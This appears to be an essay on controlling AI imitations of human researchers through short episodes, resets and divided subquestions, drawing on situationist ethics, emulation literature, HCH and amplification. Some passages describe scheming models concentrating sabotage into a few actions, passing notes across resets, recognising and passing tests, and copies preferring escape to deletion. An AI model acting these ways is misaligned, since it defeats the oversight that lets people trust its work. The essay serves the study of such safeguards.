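# Short episodes and divided tasks as safeguards when AI systems imitate human researchers

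## Why limit the situation instead of trusting the person

An *imitation* of a person is an AI system trained or prompted to produce what that person would produce in the same circumstances. Imitations interest people who work on AI safety because they seem to offer a lot of research labour from a familiar source. Developers could choose a researcher with good judgement and a good record, copy what she does, and run the copy as often as the work requires. But a person's conduct depends heavily on her circumstances, and so will the conduct of a faithful copy. One response is to control the circumstances by running the imitation only briefly and showing it only one small question at a time.

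Suppose a laboratory has an AI that imitates a researcher the laboratory trusts, and it wants to know whether a proposed test for deception in language models works. It could let the AI work alone for a month, choosing its own reading, running its own experiments and handing in a report at the end. Or it could split the problem into several thousand small questions and start the AI afresh on each, with an hour to answer.

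A *call* is one run of the imitation, from the input it receives to the answer it returns. The month of work is a single, very long call. The hour-long calls are *bounded episodes*, meaning calls with a fixed, short limit on working time or number of steps. Between them the laboratory performs a *reset*, which ends one call and starts the next from the same saved state, with no memory of the last. Each call also has a *narrow context*, meaning that the laboratory gives it only the material needed for its own question. This works only for a *self-contained subquestion*, one that somebody could answer without knowing the larger task it serves. "Does line 14 of this proof follow from lines 9 to 13?" usually qualifies, unlike "Is this project still worth pursuing?"

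Doing hard work through many small consultations is an established idea in AI safety. Its idealised form is HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), a tree in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of himself, who can do the same. *Amplification* is the practical version, which makes a more capable system by letting one agent consult many copies of itself or of an assistant.

The researcher's record of honest, careful work may owe as much to her office as to her character, so it doesn't show that her imitation can be trusted to run for a month without restrictions. The laboratory has watched her work among colleagues who would notice an odd result, on projects she could put down in the evening. Nobody has watched her work for a month with no one to talk to and nobody checking.

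### Stable conduct and consistent conduct

Beginning in the late 1990s, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris made this kind of worry into a general argument about character. They defend *situationism*, the view that circumstances explain conduct better than broad character traits do. *Lack of Character* (Doris 2002) starts from experiments in which small changes of circumstance had large effects. In one, seminary students in a hurry passed by a man slumped in a doorway, and in another, most of Stanley Milgram's volunteers gave a screaming victim what they believed were dangerous shocks because an experimenter politely told them to.

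The earlier paper by Doris (1998), *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, opens with a less dramatic case. Isen and Levin planted a dime in the coin-return slot of a public telephone for some callers and left the slot empty for others. An accomplice then dropped a folder of papers in the caller's path. Fourteen of the 16 callers who found a dime helped, but only one of the 25 who found nothing did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) notes replication problems with this study, but adds that many others on mood and helping found a similar pattern. It also describes an experiment by Latané and Rodin in which people heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Seventy per cent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. Many people in these experiments helped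 when they had found a dime or were alone, and Harman and Doris base their case on how little the situation had to change for most people not to help.

In "Character and Consistency", the second chapter of his book, Doris then separates two properties that people often conflate when they talk about honesty or courage. A trait is *stable* if people reliably show it over repeated trials of similar situations. It is *consistent* if they reliably show it across varied situations, including some that make it hard. A researcher who reports every failed experiment to her own group, week after week, shows stable honesty in group meetings. That record does not settle whether she is equally honest in a grant application or a referee's report on a rival's paper, which would require consistency. A *global trait* is a disposition, such as honesty, that people show across many kinds of situation, while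 a *local trait* is steady over time but only within one narrow kind.

Doris treats "reliably" as a matter of probability. A person who has a trait shows the relevant behaviour with a probability markedly above chance in conditions that call for it. Not every situation is good evidence of a trait. If nearly everyone at a party is friendly, an observer learns little about one guest from her friendliness. Doris calls a situation diagnostic when it is unfavourable enough to the behaviour that the person's own dispositions explain what she does better than the situation does.

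A 1920s study of schoolchildren by Hartshorne and May shows how behaviour can be consistent within one kind of situation but not across different kinds. *Virtue, character and situation* (Webber, 2006) reports that more than eight thousand children aged eight to sixteen had chances to cheat on tests, fake athletic records or take unattended money. Children who cheated in one exam were likely to cheat in the next, but cheating in exams seemed unrelated to stealing. Doris uses the study only to illustrate his view, since adults may well be more consistent than children.

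Based on the adult experiments, he denies that *most* people have global traits, but allows that a few may be thoroughly compassionate or thoroughly cruel. Harman was blunter. According to the PhilArchive abstract of his 1999 paper *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology*, there is no evidence for character traits in the relevant sense, and people believe in them because of the "fundamental attribution error", the habit of crediting character with what the situation produced. By 2009, according to another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, on moral psychology, he was writing that social psychology does not demonstrate the absence of character traits. The same entry says that all mainstream parties now treat behaviour as the product of both person and situation. They still dispute how broad the personal part is.

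Doris thinks people's traits are narrow. He accepts local traits because people behave consistently when much the same situation recurs, and because they differ from one another in how they behave in it. But local traits may be extremely fine-grained. A person might reliably help pick up dropped papers after finding a dime and reliably not help after finding none. Even "good at research" may be too broad a description. Some philosophers hold that virtues at least go together within one domain of life, so that a scholar who does commendable work is both diligent and honest in it, whatever she is like as a teacher. *Character and Consistency* grants that domains matter but predicts conflicting traits within a single domain too. A month of unsupervised research involves many situations, and on this view trust earned in some does not carry over to the rest.

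### Advice for people, applied to imitations

Doris argues that people should put less effort into building a character that holds up anywhere, and more into noticing which features of their surroundings influence them. They should look for situations that make good conduct easy and avoid ethically dangerous ones. In his example, a flirtatious colleague invites a married person to dinner while her spouse is away. Someone who trusts in her own uprightness goes and relies on it after the wine, while someone who has taken the experiments to heart declines, perhaps by telephone, in what Doris calls a "cool" context, where her values still guide what she does. He doesn't guarantee that this approach will work, since many dangerous features of situations are as inconspicuous as an empty coin slot, and people who know all about Milgram's experiments may not recognise the same pressure in a meeting.

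A laboratory that chooses short calls follows this advice on the imitation's behalf, deciding calmly before the run starts. Webber mentions, without pressing it, the objection that a person's power to arrange her own situations is always limited. A laboratory has much more control over the imitation's situation, because it sets the input, working time and memory outright.

If local traits are common and global ones rare, the laboratory may be able to predict the imitation's conduct without knowing much about its character. The reasoning goes like this:

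1. Local traits are steady: an agent that has behaved well in one narrow kind of situation tends to behave well when that situation recurs.
2. A short, standard call is one narrow kind of situation.
3. So observed good conduct in such calls is a guide to conduct in later calls.

Doris remarks in a note that regular good behaviour across undemanding situations is no evidence of virtue, and an hour spent checking a line of a proof is about as undemanding as research gets. Ten thousand honest answers of that kind would be very little evidence of how the imitation would behave if it ran its own experiments for a month. But the laboratory doesn't need that evidence if it never gives the imitation that much time and control.

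"Steady" has to meet a stricter standard here than it does in moral psychology. Anyone would call a disposition that shows itself 99 times in 100 a trait, but over 5,000 calls it still produces about 50 bad ones. Observation can tighten the estimate. If each call carries the same independent chance *p* of misconduct, then the probability that 1,000 calls are all clean is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops to 0.05 when *p* is about 0.003. So after 1,000 clean calls the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below roughly 0.3 per cent, which still allows up to 15 expected bad calls in the next 5,000. The calculation also assumes that the laboratory can recognise misconduct and that the later calls are of the same kind as the ones it watched.

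That last assumption is premise 2 again, and situationism gives a reason to doubt it. If a coin in a slot can turn one situation into another, two calls with the same format and time limit may also be different situations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the psychologist Walter Mischel and his colleagues distinguish a situation's *nominal* features, which an outside observer would list, such as the place and the event, from its *psychologically salient* features, which have meaning for the person in it. A man who is criticised both at the office and at the bowling alley may react the same way in both places, because for him they are alike. Conversely, two calls with the same format and length may differ for the imitation. Both might ask it to check a lemma, but one lemma belongs to a stranger and the other supports the researcher's own best-known theorem. Narrow context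 can help by leaving out whose lemma it is, unless the imitation recognises it anyway.

The evidence for premise 1 comes from people. The laboratory would be observing the imitation, not the researcher, so the imitation does not strictly need to be perfect, but its own conduct must be steady in the way that people's seems to be. Only experiments on language models can show whether it is.

### What follows if the critics are right

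Harman and Doris were attacking Aristotelian virtue ethics, the tradition that builds moral theory around good character. Perhaps the most common reply from its defenders is that virtue is rare. Plato and Aristotle thought so too, and if they were right, we should expect most people to fall short in experiments. The laboratory's researcher may be one of the few virtuous people, but the laboratory could know that only if it had seen her act well when doing so required sacrifice and was unusual, and an ordinary good record contains little evidence of that kind. The reply doesn't undermine the inference from short calls, because that inference doesn't require virtue.

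*Errors about errors* (2002) accepts the experimental data for the sake of argument but holds that the experimental situations were inadequate tests of anyone's character. If so, global traits may be more common than Doris believes, and the month-long run less risky. The laboratory would then have to ask whether its own tests are adequate. *The Indispensability of Character* (2001), by a critic of Harman, explores a middle position in which traits are specific to kinds of situation and consist in probabilities. This is very close to the local trait in premise 1.

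Another reply is that the experiments show one good disposition outweighing another. Perhaps Milgram's volunteers were compassionate but also deferred to expertise, and perhaps the silent bystanders trusted the judgement of the calm stranger beside them. Webber generalises this. He defines a trait as a disposition to be inclined, with a certain strength, towards a kind of action when some feature of the situation is present, and what a person does depends on which of her competing inclinations is strongest. On this reading, people who hear the cries from the next room fall into three groups: 7 per cent would help whether alone or beside a passive stranger, 63 per cent only when alone, and 30 per cent in neither case. This assumes that anyone who helps beside a passive stranger would also help alone, which seems safe enough.

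On Webber's theory, an observer who knows how strong each inclination is can predict how someone will act in a new combination of familiar features, whereas on Doris's, each new combination may bring out a trait that nobody has seen before. If Webber is right, premise 2 can be looser than it looks, because later calls need not match the earlier ones as long as all their features are familiar. But good conduct then shows only that the better inclinations were the stronger ones in those calls. An imitation might have a strong tendency to tell questioners what they hope to hear, and thousands of routine questions might never include one where this conflicts with telling the truth.

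The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver object to a different claim, that situational forces explain conduct better than mental states do. They argue that people who stay in their seats during an apparent emergency are confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves, and don't realise how strong that fear is. The format of a call doesn't show how the imitation interprets it, so a laboratory that standardises the format may leave the real cause of bad conduct in place. But a laboratory that has identified a cause can sometimes remove it. If the cause was embarrassment, or whatever fills its role in a language model, a call with no audience and no past leaves few occasions for it.

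Some virtue ethicists go further and say that much of the variation in behaviour reflects good sense. A wise person speaks frankly or holds back depending on what the occasion demands. This does not explain the dime experiment very well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, nobody would cite an empty coin slot as a reason for not helping. The argument is stronger for research. A good researcher abandons a promising line when a result from elsewhere undermines it, but an imitation that sees one lemma for one hour cannot, however sound its judgement.

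Limiting the imitation to short calls on small tasks raises two questions. How much harm could bad character still do, either within a single call or through the way the answers combine? And what research does a laboratory lose when no run of the imitation lasts long enough, or sees enough, to understand the whole problem?

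## Theory: what short runs and resets protect against

The laboratory could show its imitated researcher the whole project on deception tests, let it choose its own methods, and still stop it after an hour and restart it from the saved state. An early version of this scheme comes from work on *whole brain emulations*, software models detailed enough to behave as a particular person would. Shulman (2010) asked in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* what would happen if anyone could copy, save and delete them freely. Nobody has built an emulation, but one would be about as faithful as an imitation can get, so the argument shows what resets might do when accuracy isn't the problem.

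### Save, test, use, delete

The owner of an emulation saves its state regularly and looks for the saved state from when it worked best. People's output varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom, so their best may be far above their average. For each short task, the owner starts a fresh copy from that state and deletes it when the task is done. If a job needs more preparation than the good spell allows, one copy reads up on it, the owner saves that copy's state, and new copies started from there do the work in short pieces. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

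The same routine produces copies whose motives are known, because every copy starts with the loyalties and dispositions of the saved state. The owner can put some copies through psychological tests and staged situations, inspect their software while they respond, and apply the results to the others. Enough new experiences could change a working copy's values and make the results out of date, so the owner deletes it before that happens and replaces it with a copy that has the tested values. Resets preserve the saved state's values whether they are good or bad. Shulman imagines entire police forces and civil services run like this, and says they could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

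The economist Robin Hanson expects much the same practice for commercial reasons. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a future in which most work is done by "spurs", copies that begin at the start of a workday and end or retire by its close. Many of their tasks take an hour of subjective time. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three, but their owners lose the chance to learn from the work. Spurs are also good at keeping secrets. For example, a police spur can search private records and report only the violations it finds.

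Hanson was less impressed by the larger claims about emulations that share values. In a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, he doubts that a mind's values are stored in something like a small file that can stay fixed while the rest of the mind adapts. As copies adjust to different work, their values may shift too, and finding and removing the differences could be expensive. This is a good objection to relying on long-lived copies to stay loyal, but it has less force against copies that run for only an hour, because the owner deletes them all and doesn't need to find out which have changed.

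His complaint about innovation is harder to answer. If one central mind allows only brief copies of itself, what the copies learn may be lost, because minds that have adapted to different tasks may be hard to merge. The single copy that does best on average may be much worse at each task than a specialist would be.

### When the risk grows with time and when it doesn't

Neither author puts numbers on drift, so the numbers here are invented. A lapse is when the imitation does something the researcher would refuse to do on an ordinary working day. Suppose that *t* hours into a run the chance of a lapse is 0.0001*t* per hour, which is close to zero at first and reaches 1 per cent per hour by the hundredth hour. The expected number of lapses in a run of *T* hours is then 0.00005*T*², and the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.00005*T*²). That probability is about 39 per cent for a single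 100-hour run, 0.005 per cent for a one-hour run, and about 0.5 per cent across a hundred one-hour runs.

If the chance of a lapse is instead a constant 0.005 an hour, the expected number of lapses in a hundred hours of work is 0.5, and the probability of at least one is about 39 per cent, however the laboratory divides the hours.

When an agent drifts, its goals or manner change gradually as a run lengthens, and the chance of trouble at any given moment rises. That chance stays constant if the cause is a weakness that was in the saved state from the beginning and causes trouble only now and then. A real imitation would probably have some of each, so the last column below combines a small constant risk with the same drift.

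| 100 hours of work, done in runs of | Drift only (0.0001*t* an hour) | Constant (0.005 an hour) | Mixed (0.001 + 0.0001*t* an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 39% | 39% | 45% |
| 10 hours | 4.9% | 39% | 14% |
| 1 hour | 0.5% | 39% | 10% |

With drift alone, the expected number of lapses is proportional to the length of a run, so halving the length always halves the number. When drift and a constant weakness are both present, most of the gain comes from shortening runs to ten hours. A laboratory in that position would do better to look for the constant weakness than to shorten its runs to ten minutes.

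Resets can also make things worse, because some mistakes, such as misreading the question, are most likely at the start of a run. If every fresh start has a 2 per cent chance of such a mistake and the rest of the run has none, one long run goes wrong 2 per cent of the time, but a hundred short runs have an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one mistake. Finding out which of these patterns language models follow requires measurement.

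Resets also limit how long a lapse lasts. Suppose the rate is again a constant 0.005 and a lapse, such as shading results to please a reviewer, continues until the run ends. In a 100-hour run, the imitation would spend an expected 21 hours or so in a lapse. Over a hundred one-hour runs, the expected total is about 15 minutes, although lapses are just as likely to occur. Resets don't provide this benefit when the flaw is active from the first minute of every run.

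How "an hour" is measured also matters, because an emulation's values change through experience. Hanson expects emulations typically to run at a thousand times human speed, so one hour of clock time would contain nearly six weeks of experience. For a language model, a limit on steps or on the amount of text it processes probably fits the argument better than a limit on minutes.

### Plans and tests

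A short run also leaves less time to form a plan and carry it out. If winning a colleague's trust, getting access to a restricted system and hiding the evidence takes twenty hours of connected work, no single one-hour run can do it. This protection works even if the imitation had bad intentions from the start rather than drifting into them, provided that it cannot leave itself instructions and that a later copy would not resume the plan from what it finds.

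A time limit works only against slow plans. A copy can delete a file or insert a false number in seconds. A commenter on AI safety researcher Josh Clymer's post *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) observes that a scheming model, one that hides its real aims while it waits for a chance to act on them, can concentrate its bad behaviour in a few actions or a short period. The time limit therefore needs to be combined with limits on what a single action can do.

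Standard short calls are easier to test, but they need almost as much total testing time as long runs if lapses are independent and the laboratory can recognise them. Suppose the laboratory wants 95 per cent confidence that 100 hours of work will be free of lapses at least 95 per cent of the time. With 100-hour runs, it needs 59 clean test runs, or 5,900 hours. With one-hour calls, it needs about 5,840 clean calls, or 5,840 hours.

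Testing short runs saves waiting time, since the laboratory can run thousands of one-hour tests side by side and have the results within hours. Short tests are also more relevant than long ones. Two 100-hour runs that begin identically will soon contain different experiments, setbacks and half-finished theories, so by the eightieth hour a clean record in one is weak evidence about the other. A reset restores the same starting point each time, so the laboratory can change one sentence of the input, run the call again and see what effect the change had. If the traits that matter are local, this repetition makes a record of good conduct informative.

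### Training data and the question-answer interval

Training an imitation of a researcher requires examples of what she does. If she works 2,000 hours a year, she produces 12,000 ten-minute samples annually, but a thirty-year career yields only three separate ten-year samples, far too few for training and too few for checking the result. An imitation that runs for ten minutes can therefore stay close to recorded behaviour, while one that runs for ten years has to extrapolate for nearly all of that time.

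The 12,000 samples are somewhat less useful than their number suggests, because most of them come from the middle of ongoing work. What the researcher writes in the afternoon depends on what she read that morning and on a conversation from the week before, but the call that the laboratory wants to imitate starts with only a written question. To get good data, the laboratory would have to have her start that way many times and record what she does. It can do this for ten-minute questions but hardly for ten-year ones.

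The question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), a proposal by Tamsin Leake, goes further and makes a person's answer over a fixed interval the basic unit of computation. Leake and Persson formalized it mathematically in *Formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. A user receives a large file of random data, the "question", and has a day to think about it before sending back a file, the "answer". An AI takes as its goal whatever she would have answered if the question file had contained something else, such as a request for a goal that would be good for humanity.

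Only one interval actually takes place. The AI estimates the others in as much detail as it needs. An answer can include requests for further intervals, so the user's notes from one imagined day can be passed to the next, or a hundred days can run at once and their results can be passed to another. Each version of the user has lived at most a day past the same morning, even though the whole chain may represent centuries of thought.

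QACI uses the interval differently from a laboratory that trains on ten-minute samples. The random file is a label that lets the AI find that particular day in the past, not an example for learning how the user thinks. Since the day is over before the AI begins pursuing its goal, the AI cannot influence what she did. The fixed interval therefore gives "what she would have answered" a reasonably definite meaning, but a very capable AI still has to predict the answer.

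Critics have pointed out that somewhere among millions of imagined days, the user will go for a walk and not come back, or spill coffee on the keyboard and send nonsense. Such accidents are the constant-risk case from the table, so shorter intervals don't reduce the total risk for a given amount of thinking. The suggested fix is to ask a thousand versions of the user slightly different questions and discard the garbled answers.

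### Recent plans mostly lengthen the run

Clymer's proposals for handing safety research to AI would also start with imitations of good researchers, but he does not keep their runs short. In the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), he sketches a simulation of the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that works for three months and creates one that can work for six. That one creates a simulation that can work for a year, and so on up to decades. Each simulation has to handle a situation only a little beyond the last, which is meant to keep it faithful.

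Three months doubled seven times is 32 years. If each doubling had an independent 95 per cent chance of preserving what mattered, all seven would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. Clymer responds to this sort of worry by arguing that errors compound only if nobody watches for them, and that faithful simulations would. They might keep a varied population of copies that break in different ways and repair one another. He also says that the doubling scheme is an illustration and probably very inefficient, and that he expects AI developers to train capable agents by more ordinary means.

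*Training AI to do alignment research* has the same emphasis. Clymer suggests training agents to imitate the most reasonable people from across the ideological spectrum, then letting them research and debate for a long time. The safeguard is that the agents start out reasonably honest and monitor one another for signs of drift. A critic in the comments doubts that even people would keep the same goals for that long, since lawyers become monks, monks become hippies, and most groups set to work on one hard problem would eventually decide to do something else. Resets would address that worry quite well, but they would also prevent the long, cumulative research that Clymer wants.

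Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) bases its optimism on work that people can evaluate through experimental feedback or formal methods. Both methods check the output, and could apply to a long run or a short one. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, builds its plan around the agent's qualities. It covers what capabilities and what kind of alignment an AI should have before people defer to it, and how to test for both.

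Another post, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, does score areas of safety research by how long their smallest useful tasks take. But short tasks score well there because AI can take them over more easily, which is a point about feasibility.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to acquire the kind of goals that motivate scheming. Long training episodes can do this, and so can short ones that reward long-term optimisation. He has also said that his estimate of the probability of scheming applies specifically to goal-directed models trained on varied, long-horizon tasks. A laboratory that trained its imitation on year-long projects and then ran it for an hour at a time might still be running a system with long-term aims. To get the full benefit of short episodes, it would have to use them in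 training as well.

### What a reset leaves in place

After a reset, every call starts with the saved state's faults as well as its virtues. Shulman's method selects the moment of highest productivity, when a person may also be most impatient with objections. In a later paper, *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* (2012), Shulman warns that early emulations might resemble brain-damaged amnesiacs whom developers had altered step by step to improve performance. He proposes that people supervise them closely while they help build better ones, and accepts that this would slow the work.

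An imitation trained on a person's behaviour may also not share that person's motives. Yudkowsky, responding to the proposal to simulate him, compared the simulator to an actress and thought she could not play him successfully without becoming dangerous herself. If he is right, the danger is present when the call begins. Clymer concedes that this may well be the case by default, and regards preventing it in the earliest simulations as most of the problem that people have to solve. Testing a fixed saved state has the advantage that the state does not change between tests, but one that has learned to recognise tests could pass them all while still being dangerous.

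The most practical difficulty is that a call with no memory can still read the last call's notes, and often has to, because an hour is otherwise too short to be useful. Suppose that notes carry over a tenth of the drift, so that each one-hour call starts with six more minutes of drift than the one before. In the drift-only example, the chance of a lapse in a hundred one-hour calls then rises from 0.5 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the notes carry over all of the drift, the chance is 39 per cent, the same as without resets.

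It is hard to pass on information without also passing on attitudes. "The reviewers rejected the last three proofs without reading them" may be a useful fact about the project, but it may also lead the next call to hide things from reviewers. Code, file names and half-finished experiments can convey the same attitudes even without notes. A human editor could remove the obvious cases, but a fixed check might not be enough. Westover and Khandelwal helped formulate the hypothesis that an initially aligned AI system will generally drift into misalignment after enough successive modifications, even if each has to pass fixed but unreliable tests of alignment. The hypothesis concerns changes to the AI, but a long chain of edited notes is open to the same process, since the attitudes that survive are the ones the editor misses.

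The protection a reset gives depends heavily on how much information can pass through it. Hanson describes a "safe" in which two spurs talk privately and then return a single bit, enough to show whether one has convinced the other. A hundred such verdicts would carry at most 100 bits. In one illustration of QACI, each imagined day can pass on a gigabyte, enough to hold a very long record of grievances. A laboratory would want something in between, perhaps a fixed form with the result, the evidence for it and the next question.

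If small changes in situation affect conduct as much as Doris believes, knowing that it will soon be deleted might considerably change how a copy behaves. An employee who cheats risks her reputation and her next job, but a copy with an hour to live has neither to lose. Shulman saw that self-concerned emulations would rather escape than be deleted, so his scheme depends on choosing people who don't mind deletion, and he thinks there may be enough of them. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a short-lived copy as a part of their lives they choose not to remember.

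Hanson adds that emulations in unusual situations will suspect that they are in a simulated test, and will be especially loyal as a result. That is reassuring only while the suspicion lasts. It is better to make the tests and the work identical, including deletion, so that the record also covers behavior in unusual situations. QACI cannot fully do this. The real user sees random noise in the file, so any version of her who finds a readable question there can work out that her day is hypothetical. She was observed only on the real day, when she did not have that knowledge.

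Finally, a reset erases an agent's mistakes, but also what it learned from them. A person who trusts a faulty instrument in January remembers the error in March, but a hundred calls from one saved state may each repeat it. Long runs also give an agent the chance to reconsider and correct the previous day's work. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post about imitating a particular person, suggests a different remedy for drift, in which the emulation keeps studying the original to stay close to her goals. Running that emulation safely for long would need a good theory of continual learning, which a copy that stops after an hour doesn't require.

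Shulman's new snapshots are a compromise. One copy studies for twenty hours, the laboratory saves it, and later calls start from that snapshot with the knowledge it gained. Any drift from those twenty hours is saved too. On the figures used above, a hundred one-hour calls from the new snapshot would have about a 19 per cent chance of a lapse, instead of 0.5 per cent. The laboratory can test the new snapshot before using it, as it tested the old one, and go back to the old one if the new one fails. It would have to repeat the test every time the imitation learned something worth keeping.

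## Theory: what dividing the question protects against

A reset limits how long an imitation works, and dividing the problem also limits how much of the problem each call receives. The main theory of how dividing it could work comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In 2016 he described HCH, the tree of copies consulting copies, and later that year he tried to work out how a group of copies could be more trustworthy than any one of them.

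### One question, two levels down

Suppose the laboratory has tried its test for deception on a hundred language models. The deceptive ones scored 70 on average and the honest ones 40. The question for HCH is whether the test works. The copy of the researcher at the top of the tree can't settle this in an hour, so she asks three smaller questions:

- Did the models in the deceptive group really deceive anyone, or were they just mistaken?
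- Could something other than deception explain the gap of 30 points?
- How often did the test flag an honest model?

A different copy takes each question. The copy who has to explain the gap suspects that deceptive models write longer answers, so she asks two further questions. She asks for the average length of the answers in each of two files, and learns that it is 310 words in one and 190 in the other. She also asks how much the score rises with length in a file of honest answers, and learns that it rises by about 20 points for every 100 words. The extra 120 words would account for about 24 of the 30 points. She reports this to the top copy, who concludes that the trial is weak evidence and recommends repeating it with answers of equal length.

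The two copies at the bottom could do their work without knowing it had anything to do with deception. This method, called *factored cognition*, solves a hard intellectual task by splitting it into self-contained subquestions that different workers answer separately.

Each subquestion must be smaller than the question it came from, so that the tree eventually ends. If every copy passed her question on unchanged, the chain would be endless and nobody would do any work. Ought, a research organisation that has also tested divided work on people, describes a way to enforce this with budgets in its survey *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Each worker has 15 minutes and a limited number of calls. When she asks a subquestion, she hands over part of her budget and gets back whatever the helper doesn't use.

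No one knows how much such a tree could achieve. Christiano estimated that ten levels of copies, each with a day to think and ten questions to ask, might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity. Together, the copies would do about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. He added that most people were less optimistic, and another commenter pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

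### Amplification and distillation

Nobody can run a billion copies of a person, so Christiano proposes to approximate HCH in rounds. The laboratory records how the researcher answers questions on her own and trains a model to give the same answers. It then gives her several copies of the model as assistants, which lets her answer harder questions. This step is called *amplification*. In *distillation*, the next step, the laboratory trains a single model to reproduce the answers that she and her assistants give together. Copies of the new model become her assistants in the next round.

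Distillation reduces the work required. If the researcher consults ten assistants and each assistant has to consult ten more, the third level of assistants alone requires 1,000 calls. With distillation, each round requires her own work, ten calls and the training.

But a distilled model sees the whole question and answers it directly. It learned from answers that a divided process produced, but nothing forces it to divide the question internally. A laboratory that relies on narrow context for protection loses that protection when it distils, and has to trust the training instead. Christiano also says that the methods described below can at best remove weaknesses inherited from the person. Weaknesses that the training process adds need a separate remedy.

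### Two forms of HCH

In the weak form of HCH, copies exchange only questions and answers, and the laboratory deletes each copy after it answers. In the strong form, which is what Christiano usually means by HCH, the copies can hold a conversation, tell one another which other copies to consult, and share memory. Ought describes a way to do this in which every reply comes with a pointer to the new state of the copy that gave it. The asker can continue from that state, or go back to an earlier one and ask something else.

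The strong form makes it easier to build up knowledge. If the researcher has never learned calculus, copies in the weak form may have to rediscover it wherever they need it, while copies in the strong form can write it down once for everyone. But a helper who has answered 500 follow-up questions has had a long run, with the opportunity for drift that resets are supposed to remove. If the top copy puts every question to one helper, the task is no longer divided. The laboratory can forbid that or cap the number of follow-ups, but it has to decide how much safety to give up for more capability.

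Even in the weak form, protection depends on a copy's position in the tree. A copy that wants to sabotage the project has to know which wrong answer would do damage. The copy measuring the two files can't tell whether a larger number would help the test or discredit it, so it doesn't know which false number to report. The copy that was looking for other explanations knows what a false answer would do.

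### Errors and votes

Dividing a task creates more places for something to go wrong. If a decision depends on ten smaller ones, each has a 1 per cent chance of being bad, and one bad one is enough to spoil the result, the decision will be bad almost 10 per cent of the time. Repeating the process over several levels could make failure nearly certain. Christiano uses the term *reliability amplification* for the problem of combining agents that usually behave well into a group that behaves well more often.

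Voting is the obvious way to reduce errors. Suppose the laboratory divides its research into 10,000 subquestions and a copy gets each one wrong with probability *p* = 0.001. The laboratory should expect ten wrong answers, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or 99.995 per cent. If it instead asks three independent copies each question and takes the majority answer, that answer can be wrong only if at least two copies are wrong. The probability of this is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about three in a million. Across all 10,000 subquestions, the chance of at least one wrong answer falls to about 3 per cent.

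This assumes that the copies make their mistakes independently. A *shared flaw* is a weakness present in every copy, which makes the copies fail together. Suppose the error rate is still 0.1 per cent, but 0.01 percentage points of it come from a shared flaw. All the copies will then get the same one in 10,000 questions wrong, and voting cannot catch those errors. The laboratory should expect about one such error in its project.

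| How the laboratory answers 10,000 subquestions | Chance of at least one wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One copy each | 99.995% |
| Majority of three, all errors independent | 3% |
| Majority of three, a tenth of errors shared | 64% |
| Majority of five, a tenth of errors shared | 63% |

Going from three copies to five hardly helps, because the shared flaw alone accounts for 63 per cent. Even with unlimited voters, the total would fall to 5 per cent only if the shared flaw affected no more than about one question in 200,000. The laboratory would do better to look for the flaw than to add more votes.

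Voting is less reliable when the voters are copies of one researcher, because they share all her misunderstandings and differ only by chance. Three colleagues have read different books and had different teachers, so an argument that fools one may not fool the others. The laboratory can create some variety among the copies by rewording the question, changing the order of the material or dividing the task differently each time. It could also imitate several people, but it would have to find several it trusts, and imitations built from the same language model may share that model's flaws.

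Copies of one person meet one requirement of Christiano's method almost by definition, because the voters must have roughly equal abilities. Otherwise, a malicious voter who is much cleverer than the others can steer them towards failures too subtle for them to notice.

### When one wrong answer matters

In a proof with 10,000 steps, a single false step can leave the theorem unproved. If the 10,000 subquestions ask whether each paper in a collection reports a certain result, one wrong answer changes the final percentage by 0.01 points. Most research falls between these two cases. A wrong answer near the bottom of the tree matters if the copy that receives it accepts it without checking and everything above depends on it. That copy may notice that an average length of 31,000 words is absurd, but probably won't notice if the helper says 310 when the true figure is 290.

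Voting also works best when there is one right answer, as in a puzzle of more than a million steps that language models have solved with the help of votes. But research questions often have many acceptable answers. Christiano gives an example with 99 good answers and one bad one, where every agent picks at random. If agents can't recognise good answers other than their own, voting can't bring the error rate below 1 per cent.

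For such questions, he suggests that three agents talk and each propose an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. Let ε be the chance that an agent is bad. The probability that two or more of the three are bad is about 3ε², which is small enough to ignore. The probability that exactly one is bad is about 3ε, and if the group then chose at random among the three proposals, the bad one would win a third of the time. The overall failure rate would be about ε, the same as for a single agent. All of the benefit therefore comes from the good agents' ability to tell good proposals from bad ones.

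Suppose ε is 0.1 per cent and they do this well enough that a lone bad proposal wins only a tenth of the time. The failure rate then falls to about 0.03 per cent. Over 10,000 subquestions, that still leaves a 95 per cent chance of at least one failure, compared with 3 per cent for questions whose answers the copies can simply compare.

A series of decisions is harder still. Three good copies may propose three different research plans, each making sense only to the copy that thought of it. Once the group picks one, it depends on that copy for every later step. Christiano says the copies must first write a plan together that any of them could carry out. This takes time away from the work, and he isn't sure the group can make up for it.

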